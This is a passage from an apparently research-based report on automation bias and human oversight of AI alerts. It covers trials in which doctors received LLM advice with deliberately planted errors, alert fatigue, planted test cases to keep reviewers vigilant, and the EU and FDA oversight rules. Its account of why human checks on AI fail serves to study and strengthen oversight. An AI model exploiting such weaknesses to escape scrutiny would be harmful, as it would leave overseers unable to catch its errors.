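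### Uncertainty from language models

Dreslin and Baweja reviewed the same problem for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Such a model can output its uncertainty as a percentage, a phrase or a picture. They concluded that nobody yet knows how analysts respond to this information or whether it helps them rely on the models appropriately. They proposed interviewing analysts at four national laboratories to find out, but had not begun the interviews when they published the review.

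The collected studies suggest that the reason for the uncertainty matters. Some uncertainty comes from chance variation that nobody can remove, and some from missing information. If the software's estimate for Tuesday is uncertain because Wednesday's laboratory results haven't arrived, the analyst can wait for them. If it is uncertain because a small county's admissions always vary a lot, one more day of admissions may not help much.

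In a study by Snehal Prabhudesai and colleagues, people without expertise said they slowed down and thought more analytically when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. Another study found that displaying uncertainty increased trust among 58% of the participants who had started with a negative view of AI. This increase in trust is a benefit only if the system deserves more trust than they first gave it.

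The review also complicates the British accreditation proposal. In interviews by Patrick Bedué and Albrecht Fritzsche, certificates appeared to raise novices' trust in AI, but experts could see them as superficial marketing and trust the system less. A badge on the alert would therefore probably have the most influence on the readers least able to judge what it certifies.

### Whether knowing about AI helps

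People with different backgrounds can read the same explanation differently. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports signs from a case study that people with technical knowledge of computing differed from others in how understandable they found an AI system's explanations and how much confidence the explanations gave them.

Upol Ehsan and colleagues followed this up in "The Who in XAI" by showing the same robots to people with and without a background in AI. One robot gave reasons for its actions in ordinary sentences, while another displayed only unexplained numbers from its internal calculations. Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. People with an AI background thought they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when they couldn't make sense of them. People without one took the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. A bare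 "85" can lead to both mistakes, so the agency can't assume that its technical staff will read it correctly.

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested whether people's characteristics affected how they used, understood and trusted explanations from a system that flagged inappropriate comments. Very few did, and only age and openness to experience, a personality trait, affected how well people actually understood the system. A single clear screen with optional detail seems a reasonable response to both results, and it is simpler to build than a personal version of the alert for every analyst.

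*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports a larger experiment on how knowledge of AI affects people's willingness to follow it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

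If people move along that curve as they learn, a short course could turn a wary analyst into an over-reliant one. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time. Those who know a little about AI may also be keener on technology, which could explain their deference.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and found the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less susceptible to automation bias. The paper suggests that training can reduce the bias, but the result may also reflect how the academy selects its students, or the many other ways they differ from the public.

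### Does training work?

In the most direct test so far, doctors trained to use language models received bad advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

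Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnosis, the evidence given for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the altered group's cases contained errors, so if the other cases were unaffected, the loss on those with errors was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

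Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors safe from wrong advice. We can't tell from the trial whether the training helped, because both groups received it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or far more.

Another Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same gap. Trained doctors with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. Because both groups had been trained, this difference is evidence for the benefit of access to the model, although the abstract presents it as evidence of a critical need for AI education. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even trained doctors left some of its good advice unused.

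Changing the display did help trained doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average judgement of three other language models. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9.

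The result supports telling readers how reliable a particular piece of advice is, not only how good the system is in general. But the doctors saw both kinds of information, so the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers had also planted the errors, so there was no reason to expect the other three models to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake of its own, similar models may make it too and give it a green light.

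Training in statistics has a better record, at least on test questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists what a positive mammogram meant, and 21% chose the best answer. After a session on natural frequencies, 87% did. There was no comparison group, and the second test came straight after the lesson. However, in experiments that Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer published in 2001, students who had spent less than two hours learning to turn percentages into frequencies still did well weeks later.

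Knowledge of the subject might protect people where AI training doesn't. Leroy and colleagues compared clinicians who had completed their medical training with others who hadn't. None of the 21 had formal education in AI. Each judged four real cases, two of them with the software's help.

| Clinicians | Correct when the software was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 decisions | 0 of 4 |
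| Training completed | 9 of 16 decisions | 4 of 6 |

The trainees' score of zero rests on only four decisions. If the two groups were equally good at rejecting wrong suggestions, chance would produce a result this bad for the trainees about 7% of the time. The wrong suggestions came from only two cases, and in one the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The pattern is consistent with the mammography experiment, where experience gave partial protection, but adds little evidence.

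Leroy and colleagues conclude that AI literacy training should accompany tools like theirs, but their experiment didn't test any such training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot lecture and chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at that stage of training is still limited. An agency could reasonably spend two hours teaching its analysts to read frequencies, but it shouldn't rely on an AI course to make up for a confusing alert.

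### A one-screen alert

For Tuesday's county, the screen could contain these seven lines.

| Line on the screen | Why it is there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Respiratory admissions unusually high on Tuesday. Cause unknown." | It reports the event and leaves the cause to the analyst | Judgement, in line with what officials told Hughes and colleagues |
| "66 admissions. Most Tuesdays: 24 to 56." | She can see the size of the rise, so she needn't guess at severity from a score | Judgement |
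| "Of 100 past alerts this strong, about 7 were real problems." | It replaces "85" and names the group that the figure describes | Evidence that frequencies help people reason and that unexplained percentages confuse them; choosing "7 of 100" over "7%" is a judgement |
| "The software did not use laboratory results or notices of recording changes." | She knows where her own evidence can add something | Judgement |
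| "Positive laboratory tests: no rise up to Monday. Neighbouring counties: normal." | She can check the alert without opening other systems | Evidence from the maze experiments that easy checks reduce over-reliance |
| "Your view: more illness / recording change / other / remind me tomorrow" | She can wait for missing information instead of guessing | Evidence that doctors often overrode alerts that came too early; the choice of options is a judgement |
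| "More detail" | It opens the number of past alerts checked, the share of real problems the software misses and the date of its last update | Judgement, following the layered approach of Hughes and colleagues |

The screen shows no recommended action, because the right one depends on the cause. It also has no traffic light, because a colour based on the score of 3.25 would only repeat that score. In the trial with doctors, the colour came from a second opinion on each case, which the agency doesn't have.

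Nobody has tested these lines together, and a busy reader may skip some of them. Before using the screen, the agency could ask a few colleagues to explain the third line in their own words. If any of them says that seven patients are infected, the wording needs work.

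## Skill, workload and responsibility once alerts are routine

An analyst who reads every line of an alert in her first week may read only the first line by her sixth month. By then she has received thousands of alerts, some for the same county day after day, and it may have been weeks since she studied a graph without an alert. Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, so they can't show how months of routine alerts affect people's skill and attention.

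### Detection without AI after months of using it

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. For a trial then under way, they switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

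| Period | AI | Examinations | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

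Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Detection may have fallen because the new patients had fewer adenomas or because the busier doctors looked more quickly, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck.

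In the last row of the table, doctors with AI found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. The result is puzzling because the same system had raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier trial, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less careful that the AI could not make up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the AI helped about as much as usual and nobody lost any skill. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

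Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice seems an unlikely reason, because the doctors still did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, not far short of the 795 in the first. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that found reduced eye movements during colonoscopy with AI, and the chess players who received a recommended move also played worse on the moves that followed. The remedy depends on the cause, since more unaided work would help doctors who are out of practice, but those who have stopped searching need a reason to search.

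### Why people check a better system less

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, set out a simple model of why attention might fall as a system improves. Suppose a check always gives the right answer but costs the worker some effort C, where a correct decision is worth 1 to her. Let e be the probability that the system is wrong about the case. She will check only if

e > C

If C is 0.10 and the system has a 15% chance of being wrong, she checks its answer and is always right. With a better system that has an 8% chance of being wrong, she accepts the answer without checking, so her decisions get worse: she is right only 92% of the time.

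She has done nothing foolish, since accepting is worth 0.92 to her and checking only 0.90. The trouble is that an error may cost her employer far more than it costs her. If the employer loses five times as much from a mistake, an 8% chance of one is well worth a check. (A real check isn't always right, which makes the loss from skipping it smaller.)

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability, which a standard test had already measured. Recruiters received no AI, a weaker AI, a better AI or a near-perfect one, and the instructions stated its accuracy. The figures below cover the last 32 applications. For each AI, the figure is the average of the group without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

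| Help | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Near-perfect AI | over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application. The evidence that they also decided better is weak. The difference in correct decisions, 75.4% against 74.4%, could easily be chance. They did better on a second measure, which gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence, but that result was of borderline statistical significance.

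Jason Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). The better AI was 85% accurate alone, but recruiters using it were only 74% accurate, so they would have done better to rely on it more. He adds that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One was said to have performed "very well" and the other only "well", and this wording may have affected recruiters more than the percentages did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy between the groups would replicate. He also quotes Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, which reports that recruiters with the high-quality AI did worse than those with none. The recruiter study's own tables show them doing slightly better.

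The experiment lasted an hour, so it provides no direct evidence about what happens over months. Judging by the model, though, the analyst's attention is likely to fail on the series without alerts. Her alerts are wrong 85% of the time, which gives her no reason to stop checking them. But only about one in 940 series without an alert has a problem, and she would have to open about 470 of them at random, on average, to find it. Under the model, she should never open them, however much she is encouraged to.

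A run of correct alerts has a similar effect, and people can easily infer too much from it. If a new system's first 10 alerts are all correct, its error rate could still plausibly be 25%. After 30 correct alerts, it could be nearly 10%. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw many wrong suggestions right after such a run. A person who stops checking after a run of correct alerts also stops finding errors, so the run appears to continue.

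### Repeated alerts for the same case

The software calculates the expected number from recent weeks. Until that average adjusts to the hospital's new form, the analyst may get the same alert about the same county every day, even though she knows the answer after the first phone call.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how clinicians respond to repeated alerts. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.3 million reminders (such as for a vaccination) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats, where the same clinician had already received the same alert for the same patient within the year.

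The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so the alerts seem to have been the problem rather than the amount of work.

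Clinicians' first response to an alert strongly predicted their later ones. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

Repeats may not be the only cause of low acceptance, because clinicians who accept few alerts may also get more repeats. A vaccination reminder, for example, usually stops once the clinician accepts it and gives the vaccine, but comes back if the clinician ignores it. The researchers also did not check which overrides were mistakes, and many were probably correct.

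Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people tire of an alert as it becomes familiar. They followed six new reminders and found no general decline. Only the one for flu vaccination in patients over 65 peaked early and then fell, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. An earlier study they cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts asking doctors to recruit patients into a clinical trial. A new colour or layout might help if familiarity were the main problem, but if the problem is repetition, the agency should send fewer repeats.

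Once the analyst has marked the county's rise as a recording change, the software could treat 66 admissions as the new normal and raise another alert only at 66 + 3 × 8 = 90. But if she was wrong and people really are ill, the higher threshold hides the outbreak, so it should expire after a week or two, or as soon as positive laboratory tests rise.

### Planted test cases

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners searching for things they almost never find. It tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test. This makes targets less rare and shows how many each screener misses.

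People doing such work are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets once they became rare again.

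Planted errors can also make people check a system's advice. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated plant with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This was a small laboratory study that didn't follow participants over months.

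At the agency, the software could add an artificial rise to a copy of one quiet county's data each week, without raising an alert, and reveal it once the analyst had finished her review. It could also plant a false alert that the laboratory results contradict. She has to know that such tests exist, and the software has to reveal each one before she phones a hospital. The tests also take time from real cases, and if the planted rises look artificial, she would learn to recognise them instead of real outbreaks.

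### Regular work without alerts

An agency could instead switch the alerts off now and then. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who briefly took over a monitoring task from an automated system were better at noticing the system's failures once it resumed.

The Polish study is a reason not to expect too much from scheduled work without alerts. In the second period, the doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI, far more than any agency would schedule, and their detection rate without AI still fell. The fall may reflect differences between the patients in the two periods, in which case the study provides no evidence about the remedy. But if AI use caused it, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

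Spending an hour a week on 10 quiet counties is useful because the analyst learns what is normal there, even though she will almost never find a missed outbreak. Planting a fake rise in the data for one of the 10 would also give her a reason to look closely.

### Feedback on how cases turned out

People need to learn how a case turned out to know whether they judged it well, but those who handle alerts often don't find out. An analyst who dismisses an alert may never learn that it was real.

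Feedback alone has not protected people well from wrong AI advice. Participants in the experiments with nurses and with GPT-4o's rationales learned the correct answer after every case and still followed wrong advice. But each case was new, so learning that the last answer was wrong did little to help them recognise the next error. The analyst sees the same counties repeatedly, so feedback that explains an error, such as "that rise was caused by the new form", may help her more than just being told she was wrong.

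The random checks that keep the count of past alerts accurate can also provide this feedback, as long as they include some alerts she dismissed and some series with no alert.

### Removing alerts that nobody acts on

Deleting useless alerts is the most direct remedy for overload. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant alerts.

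That fall in the override rate may have happened without pharmacists paying more attention. Suppose they override 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode. They now override 43 of the remaining 50, so the rate falls from 93% to 86% even if they treat those alerts as before. They do have half as many interruptions, which is a benefit in itself.

A randomised trial of public health messages, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, provides better evidence on attention. Each extra message per week lowered people's odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

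An alert that nobody acts on may still be right, because people may have stopped reading it. Before removing such an alert, the agency should check a random sample of its past cases. If catching a real problem is worth 30 checks, an alert is worth raising when it has more than a 3.2% chance of being real. The agency would need to check about 90 cases without finding a real problem to be fairly confident that the chance is below 3.2%. If the analyst already has more alerts than she can check, the threshold rises to 13%, and about 20 cases without a real problem are enough.

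### When accepting is the safe choice

None of these measures will help much if the agency makes it hard to reject an alert. Many systems let users accept an alert with one click but require a written reason to reject it. This gives users a reason to accept alerts they don't believe, though the rule seems sensible because wrongly rejecting an alert can do great harm.

Let A be the personal cost to the analyst of accepting a false alert, B the cost to her of rejecting a real one, and w the trouble of writing a reason. If she thinks the alert has probability p of being real, she will reject it only if

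p × B + w < (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to p < (A − w) / (A + B)

Suppose a needless warning is as bad for the public as a missed outbreak. She should then reject any alert with less than a 50% chance of being real. But she can blame the software for a needless warning, whereas only her name is on the decision to reject a real alert. Suppose B is therefore 4 when A is 1, and w is 0.2. She will then reject an alert only if its chance of being real is below 16%, so she will send some warnings that she thinks are probably wrong.

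Removing the written reason raises the limit to only 20%. Keeping the written reason but making the two mistakes equally bad for her raises it to 40%. With these invented numbers, the fear of blame matters much more than the form. An agency can easily fix the form by asking for a short reason, such as "more illness" or "recording change", whichever answer she gives. To even out the blame, managers have to review some accepted alerts as well as rejected ones, and treat a needless warning as a mistake too.

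People do sometimes resist such pressure, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did despite needing a supervisor's approval.

### Accountability and blame

Although fear of blame can distort decisions, experiments suggest that holding people responsible can also reduce automation bias. In another flight simulator study, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites the result as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with automation.

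In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. But that comparison came after the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to call themselves accountable. The experimenters' instruction may also have added little because pilots already answer for an aircraft every working day.

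Accountability can help only where the person has some control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that organisations often blame the nearest human for failures that person could hardly have prevented. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

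One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut while cooling water escaped through it, and they received much of the blame. The argument rests on a few case histories, so it shows how blame can move to the operator but not how often it does. It also doesn't imply that operators are never at fault.

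After a missed outbreak, the agency's records would show an alert that the analyst never opened, but they might not show that she had 58 alerts that day and time for 20. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision software may also weaken its users' sense of responsibility. An organisation could then hold a reviewer more responsible for decisions just as she comes to feel less responsible for them.

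The agency can avoid some of this by holding people responsible for what they control. The analyst can answer for whether she looked at the laboratory results before sending a warning. Her managers should answer for the threshold, the number of alerts and the time she has to check them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts duties on both the companies that supply certain "high-risk" systems and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

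Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Awareness offers limited protection, since Skitka's students followed wrong advice even after a warning, and the doctors in Pakistan did so even after training. The rights to override and stop the system are more concrete, but they help only if someone notices an error.

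Many alerts fall outside these rules. For example, the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. Software that only counts hospital admissions by county does not obviously fit any of the listed uses.

The duties do not apply yet either. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

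### The FDA's guidance on clinical software

American law uses human review differently, to decide which software is not regulated as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the official guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains when software that advises clinicians is not legally a device. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics of the text issued on 29 January 2026, lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet.

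Under the fourth criterion, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely primarily on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that suppliers describe in plain language the data the software needs, how its makers developed it, and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts and unknowns for each patient, such as missing data. The FDA warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant information first, much as the one-screen alert does with its "more detail" button.

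Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and its guidance states that automation bias increases in such situations. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary records may escape regulation, but the same software would be a device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Software that fails the criterion is regulated as a device, not banned.

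*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third, but that its overall approach is the same. The guidance still doesn't define when a decision is time-critical. It is not legally binding, and it covers software for clinicians treating individual patients, not tools for the analyst's county data.

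Review takes time, as the FDA says, but clinicians who have the time may not use it. The hospital clinicians who were shown heatmaps from deliberately biased models could see the basis of each diagnosis, but this gave them little protection. The US approach depends more than the EU's on clinicians actually reviewing the evidence, because giving them the chance to do so can help exempt software from device regulation. In the EU, providing that chance is one of several requirements for a regulated system.

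### Can people do what the rules assume?

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can say that a person will catch the errors. When errors get through, that person is also easy to blame, as Elish described.

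Much of the evidence supports him. Radiologists, nurses, pilots and trained doctors have all followed advice they had the means to question. But the workers in Allegheny County caught some of the faulty scores, and the crime analysts in Britain noticed a chart with the wrong data. Both groups had information from outside the software. People's ability to oversee a system seems to depend on the system and on what else they know, so an organisation can't establish whether its own staff can do so just by citing research on other people's work.

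An agency can find out whether its staff catch the system's errors by testing them on known errors before deployment. This reply to Green is largely his own proposal, which was that agencies show evidence that people can perform the oversight a policy relies on, and submit it for public review, before they use the algorithm. If the staff can't find the errors, the agency has to change the design or do without the system rather than simply add a reviewer.

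However, a test before deployment can't show what happens once alerts become routine. During the test, staff are fresh, know they are being watched, and haven't yet seen a long run of correct alerts or the same false one 20 times. The agency therefore needs to repeat the test after several months of ordinary work. It could use the planted cases described above to do this without stopping that work.

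## How to test whether alerts improve decisions

Planted cases show whether staff catch particular errors. The agency also needs to know whether it makes better decisions with the alerts than without them, and the easiest figures to collect don't measure that.

### Four figures that can mislead

Suppliers usually report how accurate their model is. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed the researcher Alex Moehring about an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, so most would have improved by copying it. Yet seeing its assessments did not change their accuracy on average. It helped when the AI was confident and hurt when the AI was uncertain. Moehring's explanation is that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its assessment as independent evidence, although it came from the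 same X-ray they were looking at.

User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether alerts improve decisions. In the earlier meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people tended to decide best with the designs they liked least.

How much people say they trust an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed it, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether people were right to follow the AI.

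The acceptance rate has the same fault, since an analyst who confirms every alert scores 100%.

### Attention, decisions and outcomes

An alert can affect what the analyst looks at, what she decides, and what happens to people's health. A test can measure any of these, but an effect on one doesn't guarantee an effect on the next. For example, she may open the county's page but misread it, or she may correctly warn the county but nobody there has time to act.

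Alerts change outcomes less than they change decisions. Suppose alerts raise the share of outbreaks for which the user sends a timely warning from 50% to 70%, and a timely warning lowers the chance that local hospitals fill up from 60% to 40%. The share of outbreaks that fill the hospitals then falls only from 50% to 46%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 90 outbreaks in each group to detect the change in timely warnings, but about 2,400 in each group to detect the change in how often hospitals fill up.

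Many trials therefore measure decisions. *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations* mainly measured the share of problems raised by alerts that doctors then addressed or resolved by changing what they did. This is reasonable if the alerts are right, and the researchers checked their quality. But doctors who followed a wrong alert could also raise the share, so an agency with many false alarms needs an independent judgement of what the right decision was.

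### The person, the system, and both together

Suppose the agency collects 100 past cases whose cause it now knows. The analyst says whether each was an outbreak, first alone and then after seeing a new AI system's answer. A colleague does the same, and happens to give the same answers as the analyst before seeing the AI's.

| Who is right alone | Cases | Analyst right after seeing the AI's answer | Colleague right after seeing it |
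|---|---|---|---|
| Both person and AI | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the person | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 78 |

Working alone, the analyst and her colleague each score 70 (55 + 15), and the AI scores 80 (55 + 25). Both adopt the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right. The analyst also keeps her own answer in 9 of the 15 cases where only she is right, so she scores 84, more than she or the AI scores alone. Her colleague keeps hers in only 3 of the 15 and scores 78.

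The AI's help raised the colleague's score from 70 to 78, so if the law requires a person to decide, the agency should give her the AI. But the AI alone would have scored 80, two points more than she scored with its help. To show both facts, a test has to compare her score with the AI's help to her score without it and to the AI's own score.

Her acceptance rate is also the higher of the two. Her final answer matches the AI's in 92 cases, and the analyst's in 86.

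The totals give every mistake the same weight. If a missed outbreak is worse than a needless warning, the agency should count the two kinds of mistake separately and weight each by the harm it does. It should also measure unaided performance in a separate session, because people who know the AI's answer is coming may put less effort into their own first answer.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

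Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn these counts into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer, out of the cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept the right answer, out of the cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
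|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 20 / 25 = 80% | 9 / 15 = 60% |
| Colleague | 20 / 25 = 80% | 3 / 15 = 20% |

When the colleague and the AI disagree, she adopts its answer 80% of the time, both when it is right and when it is wrong, so she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

The ratios leave out the 60 cases where the person and the AI agreed, because nobody can tell whom she relied on there. They also require a recorded first judgement. If a is relative AI reliance and s is relative self-reliance, the combined score in this example is

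55 + 25a + 15s

This score beats the AI's 80 only if 15s > 25 × (1 − a). If a is 80%, the analyst must keep more than 5 of her 15 right answers. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with AI does better than either would alone, so the analyst meets this standard and the colleague does not.

Neither ratio depends directly on how many cases of each kind the test contains. This is useful because researchers often include extra errors. In one such experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews for each person so that half of its advice was wrong. When the advice came without explanations, people's relative AI reliance was 30% and their relative self-reliance was 72%. Their accuracy fell by about 1.6 percentage points after they saw the advice.

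If the AI's advice had been right at its normal rate of 86% and the two ratios had stayed the same, people's accuracy would have risen by about 9 points. This assumes that they were equally good at judging reviews the AI got right and reviews it got wrong. People would still have been far less accurate than the AI alone.

The eardrum experiment with invented AI probabilities shows what the ratios add to an accuracy figure. Hedman and colleagues reported that overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. By their counts, when participants were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept the right answer in 148 of 322 cases (46%). When they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). The second figure may be too low, because the same counts give a final accuracy of only 70%, not the reported 75%. The ratios leave out 44 cases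 in which the participant's first answer and the advice were both wrong but the participant then chose the right diagnosis, which was possible because there were three to choose from.

An explanation can improve one ratio and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on contributing factors, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong, and how often the reverse is true. Neither ratio can be calculated for a person who never disagrees with the AI, because the denominator would be zero.

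A single combined score can hide whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations' effect on following the AI also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the higher scores are not evidence that participants got better at distinguishing them.

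Anyone comparing studies also has to check the definitions, because the same behavior can have different names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, shows that switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

### How well could anyone have done?

The analyst scored 84. She would have scored 95 by picking the right answer in every disagreement, but nobody could be expected to do that unless the evidence showed who was right each time. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a fairer standard, which is the score of an ideal reader who sees the same evidence and both answers, knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and picks the one more likely to be right.

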